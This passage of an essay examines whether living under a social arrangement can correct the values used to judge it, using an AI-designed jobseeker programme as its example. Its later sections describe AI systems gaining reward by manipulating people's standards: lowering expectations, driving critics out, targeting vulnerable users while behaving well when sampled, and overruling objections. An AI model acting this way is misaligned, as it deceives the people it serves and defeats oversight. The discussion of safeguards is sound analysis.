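- It produces a consistent group ranking, whatever the voters' own rankings are.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
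- No single voter always gets her way.

Arrow's theorem applies only when there are three or more options, and even then it doesn't mean that every vote goes wrong. The rule could also avoid the theorem by including how strongly voters feel, but that requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings, which brings back the problem of the scales. Tacchetti and colleagues add that when voters only rank the options, they can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under almost any acceptable system.

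Designers also have to decide who votes. Suppose jobseekers are 5% of adults, all of them want B, and 60% of everyone else wants A. In a national vote A wins with 57%, while in a vote among jobseekers B wins unanimously. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that the simple majority rule in Democratic AI risks a tyranny of the majority, and that training a system on votes leaves out deliberation and representative institutions. A country can protect minorities with rights that no vote can override, but it then has to justify its choice of rights by something other than votes.

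### Policies that win whatever the weights

Sometimes nobody needs to agree on the weights. If programme C put 57% of jobseekers in work and gave them a mean satisfaction of 6.7, it would beat both A and B for every positive λ. Even without such a clear winner, rough agreement can be enough. If everyone thinks λ is between 0.02 and 0.10, they should all choose A over B. In the Botswana tutoring tests, having a parent or carer lead half the call raised learning by at least 0.20 SD for less than 50 cents a child, and hardly anyone's values would make that a poor use of money.

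An AI could do a great deal of good by searching for policies like these, and this is probably the most useful response to the circularity. It still depends on a list of outcomes and a judgement about which weights are plausible. Adding outcomes to the list helps the AI notice harms, but makes it less likely that one policy will be ahead on all of them. If two policies are equally likely to be ahead on each of several independent outcomes, the chance that one of them is ahead on every outcome is 1/2 for two outcomes, but only 1/512 for ten.

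When no policy wins outright, someone has to pick from those that remain. Spizzirri sees three options: use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask people each time, which would not scale. Asking people seems practical for the few large decisions a parliament makes in a year, but it is much less practical for an AI that adjusts thousands of small rules a week.

Spizzirri also draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there is no correct λ for an AI to discover, however good its data. Some choices of λ would still be absurd, such as one that would leave half of all jobseekers without work to raise satisfaction by a hundredth of a point. So on Berlin's view, an AI could rule out some policies but could not completely rank the rest.

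### Arrangements that are right whatever their results

Every standard so far depends only on a policy's effects. Suppose a trial found that taking the vote away from people on benefits raised employment and did not reduce satisfaction, even among those who lost the vote. Many people would still reject the policy. They would say that a state owes all its citizens an equal say because they are equals, whatever the effect on employment. They might also think that an official should hear a jobseeker's side before stopping her payments, even if hearings never changed a decision.

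In Olken's trial in Indonesia, direct votes hardly changed which projects villages chose, but they made villagers more satisfied. Someone who cares only about results can count that satisfaction in favour of voting. But anyone who thinks the villagers would have had no less of a claim to vote if satisfaction had not risen believes in a reason for voting that the trial did not measure.

Consequentialists, who hold that only results matter in the end, can reply that these results are too narrow. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a full description of an outcome includes how it came about. Two towns with the same jobs and incomes are then in different situations if officials in one of them stop payments without a hearing. An AI could include this in its score:

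score = employment share + λ × mean life satisfaction + μ × share of jobseekers treated fairly

This is a good reply to the objection that fairness can't be measured at all, since researchers can count hearings. But it allows a large enough rise in employment to outweigh unfair treatment. If μ is 0.5, treating 10% of jobseekers unfairly lowers the score by 0.05, and a 6-point rise in employment more than makes up for it. A larger μ only increases the rise in employment needed. An infinite μ would commit the AI to spending its whole budget on removing the last risk of an unfair decision.

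Counting unfair decisions also has the strange consequence that an official would improve the score by making one unfair decision to prevent five elsewhere. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights limit what each person may do to others, rather than setting a total of violations for everyone to minimise. A consequentialist can adjust the score again, so that an official's own unfair acts count for more than those she fails to prevent. With enough adjustments, the score may give the same verdicts as Nozick's limits, but then the limits determine the score.

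Whichever side is right, the jobseeker trial can't supply μ any more than it could supply λ. A parliament that believed in such limits could forbid the AI from testing any policy that removed the vote or the right to a hearing, and let it compare the rest. The AI might then discover which kind of hearing corrects the most mistakes, but the people who wrote the ban would have supplied the reason for holding hearings at all.

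## Can living under an arrangement correct the standard used to judge it?

People who write such a ban or choose λ can be wrong, and they sometimes find out by living with the result. Suppose a parliament sets λ at 0.05 and puts every jobseeker in programme A. Three years later, many members have met people who went through it, and most now think that 0.05 undervalues contentment. They could not have learned this from the AI's score, because A still had the best score. The most promising reply to the charge of circularity is that people have to choose a standard before they can judge anything, but they can also test that standard by using it.

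### Mill's breakdown

John Stuart Mill recommended such tests in *On Liberty* (1859). *When Experiments in Living Go Awry* (Swan, 2007) quotes his view that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically" by anyone who wants to try them, as long as doing so doesn't injure others. Mill thought customary morality rested on experience that might be too narrow or that people might have misread.

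Mill's own life had been an experiment of this kind, though he had not chosen it. His father educated him at home to promote Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At 20, Mill realised that he would not be happy even if all the reforms he was working for came about at once, and he was depressed for months. He began to recover when a passage in a memoir moved him to tears, and he later found a lasting kind of happiness in Wordsworth's poetry.

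Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treats Mill's breakdown and recovery as evidence against Bentham's theory. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, explains that Anderson tests a theory of the good by whether it helps a person understand themselves. The person must find the theory compelling, and it must explain both their crisis and their recovery. Bentham's theory met neither condition for Mill. He came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others, which explained why the prospect of successful reforms had left him unmoved and why poetry helped.

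This is weak evidence about causes. Overwork or his father's severity could have made Mill depressed whatever theory he had learned, and many people recover from depression in time whatever they read. But a single case can count against a theory that is supposed to hold for everyone. If Mill described his experience accurately, he found a difference between pleasures that Bentham's theory leaves out. His case can't show that his replacement theory is true of other people.

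A social arrangement needs a group to try it. Ryan Muldoon's *Expanding the justificatory framework of Mill's experiments in living* (2015) extends Mill's idea to politics. Muldoon argues that a political culture is justified more by people's ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives than by their agreement on shared reasons. According to Schliesser, Muldoon thinks large experiments can test rules for living together as well as personal goals.

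Schliesser's example of a collective experiment is New Lanark, a Scottish mill village that the industrialist Robert Owen ran in the early nineteenth century. Owen housed and educated his workers, postponed child labour, and made large profits. He said the village had proved his principles for all times and places, though he published no data. He had the villagers taught those principles from an early age, so if they grew up to approve of New Lanark, their lessons may have been the reason.

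### Values as hypotheses

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that people could test any value judgement by acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, which Anderson also wrote, sums up his view of value judgements as "try it, you'll like it". For example, a woman who can't digest lactose judges that ice cream is good, eats some, gets a stomach ache and revises her judgement.

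Critics object that this method tests only the means to an end, not the end itself. The woman already wanted to avoid stomach aches, and the experiment showed her how. Dewey replied that people don't fully know what they want until they know what it involves. A man buying a suit usually cares more about price and durability than style. But he needs this suit for interviews that could lead to a much better job, and only while comparing the suits does he decide that style should count for more.

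The parliament could treat λ the same way. Setting it at 0.05 amounts to predicting that people who live with A's results will still think the extra jobs are worth the lost satisfaction. If many of the jobs turn out to last three months, and people took them because they felt hounded, the prediction has failed. The parliament might then raise λ or add the length of jobs to the list of outcomes. Either way, it would be revising the standard in response to a result, which it couldn't do if the score were fixed.

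Parliament still needs some values to judge that hounding people is bad. Dewey accepted that deliberation always stops at something people hold dear, but he thought they could examine that too on another occasion. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that sailors have to rebuild at sea, replacing some planks while they stand on others. People can likewise test some values while relying on others, which answers the objection that nobody can test a standard without assuming one. But each revision could look like an improvement at the time and still leave their values worse.

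Philip Kitcher tried to explain what "better" means here in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He argues that ethics began as a way to reduce conflict in small groups whose members often ignored one another's needs. People make moral progress when they solve such problems, much as engineers improve a machine without having a perfect machine in mind. But people can disagree about what the problem is, as when slaveholders thought it was slave revolts. In his later work, Kitcher therefore says that, ideally, everyone affected by a practice should take part in an informed and sympathetic discussion of it.

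### Discontent as feedback

*Moral Realism* (1986), by the philosopher Peter Railton, gives an account of what people could be learning from experience. It defines a person's objective interests as, roughly, what she would want for herself if she were fully and vividly informed. It calls an arrangement socially rational to the extent that fully informed people would approve of it if everyone's interests counted equally.

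Railton argues that an arrangement that neglects a group's interests creates a potential for unrest. Morale falls, people feel alienated and officials lose authority, sometimes while everybody still believes the arrangement is just. If the group can organise, it presses for its interests to count for more, as excluded groups did in the campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining. Railton concludes that we can cautiously use history as "something like experimental evidence" about which practices serve people's interests.

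On this view, a claim about what ought to be can help explain an event. A builder might explain why a roof collapsed under snow by saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker. A historian might likewise explain a revolt by saying that the society ought to have taken its peasants' interests into account. Critics reply that "ought" adds nothing to the explanation. In their view, the peasants revolted because they were hungry and powerless, and we can say so without claiming that anybody wronged them.

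Discontent is also an unreliable signal, which is a more serious problem for an AI. Railton acknowledges that a neglected group may be too scattered or frightened to protest, or that its upbringing may have taught it to want little. Plantation slavery in the Americas lasted for hundreds of years. Children and future generations can't organise at all, while privileged groups protest loudly when they lose their privileges. To decide which protests deserve an answer, an AI would have to assume that everyone's interests count equally, and Railton says that his argument presupposes a particular moral theory. Discontent can therefore show whose interests an arrangement neglects, but not that those interests should count equally.

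### Which theories of value allow this?

Whether experience can be evidence about value depends on what value judgements are. Philosophers disagree about this, and the main positions have different implications for an AI.

| View | What makes a value judgement correct | Is life under an arrangement evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalism (Railton) | Facts about people and their interests | Yes |
| Pragmatism (Dewey, Kitcher) | It solves the problem and survives further testing | Yes, since passing such tests is what justifies it |
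| Expressivism | No independent fact, because the judgement expresses an attitude | It can give people reason to change an attitude, in light of others they hold |
| Non-naturalism (G. E. Moore) | A moral fact that is not a natural fact | Only with the help of moral intuition |
| Kantian rationalism | Principles that every rational agent must accept | Only about how to apply the principles |
| Error theory | Nothing, since no such judgement is true | No |

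*The Many Moral Realisms* (2014) describes how Moore sharpened this debate in the early twentieth century by accusing naturalists of a "naturalistic fallacy". Suppose somebody proves that programme B best serves everyone's informed interests. It still seems sensible to ask whether B is good, so Moore concluded that goodness must be something other than serving those interests. Railton's comparison with chemistry suggests a reply. Chemists used valence, an atom's capacity to form bonds, to explain how elements combine, and physicists later explained valence in terms of atomic structure. Somebody could understand the word "valence" without knowing the physics, and may likewise understand "good" without knowing what goodness consists of.

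Pragmatists don't need to win this argument. *Dewey's moral philosophy* (Welchman, 2010) explains that Dewey thought value judgements could be true or false in a practical sense without any special moral facts for them to match.

These views differ more about what an AI's records prove than about what it should record. An expressivist and a naturalist would both want to know that jobseekers felt hounded. But an AI that treated people's experience as settling which arrangement is good would be taking a side in an unresolved philosophical dispute.

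### Choosing a life and being assigned one

Mill's experiments differ from randomised trials in more than their size.

| | Randomised trial | Experiment in living |
|---|---|---|
| Who lives under the arrangement | People assigned by chance | Usually people who chose it |
| Who judges it | Researchers, by outcomes they chose beforehand | The people living under it, by standards they may revise |
| What the result looks like | A score with a margin of error | An account of what went well or badly, and why |
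| What it does best | Shows what the arrangement caused | Shows that the standard left something out |

A study of people who chose to live in a commune would suffer from selection bias. Random assignment solves that problem but removes the choice, and Mill thought that a person's own way of arranging her life was best for her partly because it was her own. If he was right, a trial that assigns people to a way of life does not test how good that life is for people who choose it freely.

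Experiments in living also lack an agreed judge. Mill thought that some ways of life were foolish or degrading, and that people could say so. Swan points out that two people who disagree about a way of life will probably also disagree about which of them has the sense to judge it.

An AI could combine a randomised trial with discussion among the participants. It could assign jobseekers to programme A or B at random, and after a year ask a hundred people from each to meet and discuss what the measurements had missed. If people in A kept describing the shame of reporting to an official, the AI could correct its list of outcomes by adding shame, then measure it in both programmes in the next trial to check whether A caused it.

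### Judges whom the arrangement has changed

All of this relies on people who have lived under an arrangement to judge it, and the arrangement may have distorted their judgement. Jon Elster discussed this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers say that people have adaptive preferences when their wants have changed to fit what their circumstances allow.

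Amartya Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Fewer than 3% of the widows did, although they were usually more deprived. Martha Nussbaum wrote about severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They seem not to have been angry about their conditions until they learned from a government programme that they could expect better. An AI that learned from satisfaction surveys could have concluded that both groups of women needed little.

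Sen and Nussbaum therefore judge arrangements partly by what people are able to do and be, such as staying healthy or taking part in politics. That protects people whose hopes have shrunk, but somebody again has to decide which of these abilities and conditions count. Outsiders can also be too quick to assume that people have lowered their hopes to fit their circumstances. The philosopher Serene Khader argues that a woman who accepts a harsh arrangement may know that it is unfair and be making the best bargain she can.

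L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes a problem that can occur even without deprivation. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach a person something she could not have known beforehand and also change what she cares about. By the time she knows enough to judge the experience, she is judging it by new values.

A guaranteed income for life might change the standard people use to judge it. Somebody who cares mainly about her career might rate a quiet life without paid work at 4 out of 10, then at 8 after living it for ten years. She now knows more about that life, which is a reason to trust the 8. But she has also become someone who likes it, and she might have come to like a career just as much if she had spent those years working. Asking more people would not show which rating to trust if the arrangement changed them all in the same way.

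### Women leaders in Indian villages

India provides an unusually good case because a new arrangement was assigned effectively at random, and researchers later studied how living under it had changed people's judgement. A constitutional amendment that took effect in 1993 required states to reserve a third of village council leaderships for women. Officials in West Bengal listed the councils in numerical order and reserved every third one, so researchers can compare reserved and unreserved councils as if a lottery had chosen them.

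In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) compared reserved and unreserved councils in one district of West Bengal and one of Rajasthan. They used villagers' formal requests to their councils as evidence of what men and women wanted.

| | West Bengal | Rajasthan |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women's public-works requests about drinking water | 31% | 54% |
| Share of men's | 17% | 43% |
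| Water facilities built or repaired per village, reserved councils | 23.8 | 7.3 |
| Unreserved councils | 14.7 | 4.7 |
| Roads in good condition, reserved councils | 41% | 90% |
| Unreserved councils | 23% | 98% |

The most persuasive evidence is that women leaders had opposite effects on roads in the two states. In West Bengal, women did much of the road work and asked for roads more often than men did, and roads were better under women leaders. In Rajasthan, men travelled to find work and asked for roads more often than women did, and roads were worse under women leaders. This suggests that women leaders were acting on women's priorities and were not simply better or worse than men at running councils.

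It also fits Railton's account of neglected interests. In West Bengal, women had recently brought a request or complaint to the council in 20% of villages with reserved councils, but in only 11% of the others. So women's silence under male leaders was not good evidence that the women were content. The spending involved a trade-off, though, because reserved councils there were less likely to have set up informal schools (67% did, against 82% of the others). We can't tell from the study which pattern of spending was better without judging whose requests should count.

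*Powerful Women* (Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2009) tested whether living under women leaders changed villagers' opinions of them. Villagers in West Bengal heard a recorded speech and a short story about a leader's decision. The leader was male for half of them and female for the other half, but the words were otherwise the same. In villages that had never been required to have a woman leader, men rated the female leader's effectiveness 0.054 standard deviations lower than the male leader's. This bias disappeared in villages that had been required to have one. Women's ratings showed no clear change.

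But men did not come to like women leaders more. In villages that had never been reserved, men rated male leaders about 1.4 points above female ones on a ten-point scale of how they felt about leaders. Exposure to women leaders did not close that gap and may have widened it slightly. Even so, women won more often where reservations had ended. In 2008, women became leaders of 18.5% of unreserved councils that had been reserved for the previous ten years, compared with 11% of those never reserved.

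### Learning or getting used to it

The men's change of opinion looks like learning for two reasons. First, the words were identical, so rating them differently because of the speaker's sex was a mistake, and men stopped making it after exposure. Second, if they had just got used to women leaders, we would expect them to like women leaders more, and they didn't. But what they learned was mostly a fact, that women can lead effectively. They could have valued effective leadership all along, so the study doesn't show that anyone learned to value something new for its own sake.

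When people's values do change, an independent check is harder to find. Railton suggests asking whether the process that produced a judgement is a reliable way of discovering moral facts. One way to apply this is to ask whether people would still have come to approve of the arrangement if it had served them badly. Owen's pupils might have, because they were taught to approve of it. Mill's change of mind passes this test more easily, since he gave up the theory he had learned when it failed him.

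The philosopher Charles Taylor proposed another test, under which a new outlook is an improvement if people who hold it can explain what the old one got wrong, and people who hold the old one can't do the same for the new one. A former smoker can explain why she used to think that smoking did no harm, but her younger self had no comparable explanation of why she would quit. This test is close to Anderson's and has the same weakness, because people who join a cult also learn a satisfying explanation of why they used to reject it.

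In *Interview by Simon Cushing*, Anderson (2014) discusses the abolition of slavery and asks how anyone could recognise moral progress without assuming that today's beliefs are right. She tentatively suggests looking at who corrected whom. Powerful people have moral biases that serve them, and a social movement can counteract those biases by forcing the powerful to listen. She doesn't think every movement does this, but a change is better evidence of moral progress if the least powerful people could object while it was happening than if they had to keep quiet.

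Randomisation can help detect simple habituation. Villages in a trial like Olken's could choose their projects at meetings one year and by vote another year, in random order. Researchers would then ask villagers which method they preferred.

| | Prefer votes after meetings first, then votes | Prefer votes after votes first, then meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern if people favour whatever they had last | 70% | 30% |
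| Pattern if votes are more popular in either order | 70% | 66% |

The second pattern would rule out a preference for the latest method, but not a change that happens once and lasts, such as an addiction or a successful indoctrination. Someone who became addicted in the first year would still want the drug at the end of the second year.

### An AI that can change its judges

An AI that people reward for the arrangements they approve of can gain in two ways. It can improve the arrangement, or it can change what people approve of:

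rise in approval = improvement by people's old standards + change in how they rate the new arrangement because their standards changed

Suppose the AI's reward is jobseekers' life satisfaction. Replacing programme A with B raises it from 6.2 to 6.6, entirely because their lives improve. The AI could instead keep A and send jobseekers daily messages suggesting that people without work deserve very little. If they came to expect less and rated the same lives at 6.8, the messages would earn a higher reward than B. A randomised trial would correctly show that the messages had raised satisfaction, but not whether people had learned something or had merely lowered their standards, because both would appear in the second part of the sum.

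In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when it can influence the preferences of the people it serves. If it uses the preferences people start with, it may hold them to views they would have outgrown. If it uses their later preferences, it gains by making them easier to please. If it acts only when a person would approve both before and after any change, it might be able to do very little. They concluded that each of the eight definitions either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

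In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with most of the others. A random sample of 50 conversations would have had about a 36% chance of including none with a vulnerable user. Simulated users are a limited guide to real ones, but the sycophantic version of ChatGPT showed that real people can also reward flattery with their approval.

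An AI that ran a benefit system could influence people without sending them any messages. It could make appeals so tiring that people stopped expecting to win them, or introduce a cut so gradually that nobody remembered the earlier payments. Trial and error would be enough to produce these effects, even without intent, if versions of the system that lowered people's expectations also got better ratings.

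### Who could check the change?

One safeguard is to ask people outside the trial, whose standards the AI has had no chance to alter. A panel from another region would probably be appalled to read about life under A with the daily messages. But outsiders have not lived under the arrangement, and they may share the prejudice that it corrects. In that study, the outsiders were the Indian men who underrated women leaders. An AI that changed nothing without outsiders' approval would be harder to corrupt but would also learn less. It would be better to investigate when insiders and outsiders disagree, without assuming that either group is right.

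If people are free to leave an arrangement, whether they stay is harder to fake than a survey answer. But they are free only if they have somewhere to go, and a jobseeker who depends on her payments may not. Researchers must also count the people who leave. Suppose 700 people rate an arrangement 7 and 300 rate it 3, an average of 5.8. If 200 of the unhappy people leave, the average rises to 6.5, although nothing has improved for anyone who stayed. An AI that counted only current members' ratings could therefore raise the arrangement's score by driving critics out.

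Open argument is a third check. Researchers could tell people how the AI had influenced them, let them hear the best case against the arrangement, and ask whether they still approved. If jobseekers who learned the purpose of the daily messages went back to rating their lives at 6.2, their higher rating had depended on not knowing it. Mill still preferred poetry even though he knew exactly how he had acquired that preference. But the AI shouldn't write both sides of the argument, because it could also win approval by being more persuasive. Critics need their own access to the records and their own way of reaching people.

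To limit the system's influence on people's judgements, the government could also bar the system that designs benefit rules from writing public messages about them, and have an independent body run the surveys. The rules themselves could still change what people expect, so the government would also need to compare people's judgements with problems they are less easily persuaded to overlook, such as hunger, illness and debt.

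### AIs that form their own moral beliefs

A more radical proposal is to build AIs that don't take anyone's approval as their goal. Such an AI would form beliefs about what matters by reasoning and observation, and revise them as people do. It would have no direct incentive to make people easier to please. After reading thousands of complaints, it might conclude that humiliation is bad in itself and that a score based on employment and satisfaction had always been the wrong standard.

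The AI's designers would still influence what it came to believe, through its training data and the kinds of reasoning they rewarded. Researchers could build several such AIs in different ways and see whether they agreed. Agreement would be only limited evidence that a conclusion did not depend on one design, because the AIs would probably have learned from much the same human writing. If they disagreed, people would need a standard for choosing between them.

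An AI of this kind would also lack the evidence that matters most in Mill's case. It could read that jobseekers felt ashamed, but having never been one, it could not report from experience whether a theory of the good made sense of that life. It could be more useful as a critic than as a judge. For example, it might notice that the complaints from programme A shared a theme that nobody had measured, and argue for measuring it in the next trial, and the jobseekers could then say whether it had understood them.

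Giving such an AI authority over the arrangements would be far riskier. If it became convinced that people's objections were only adaptive preferences, it would have a reason to overrule them, and it could take every further objection as more evidence that it was right.
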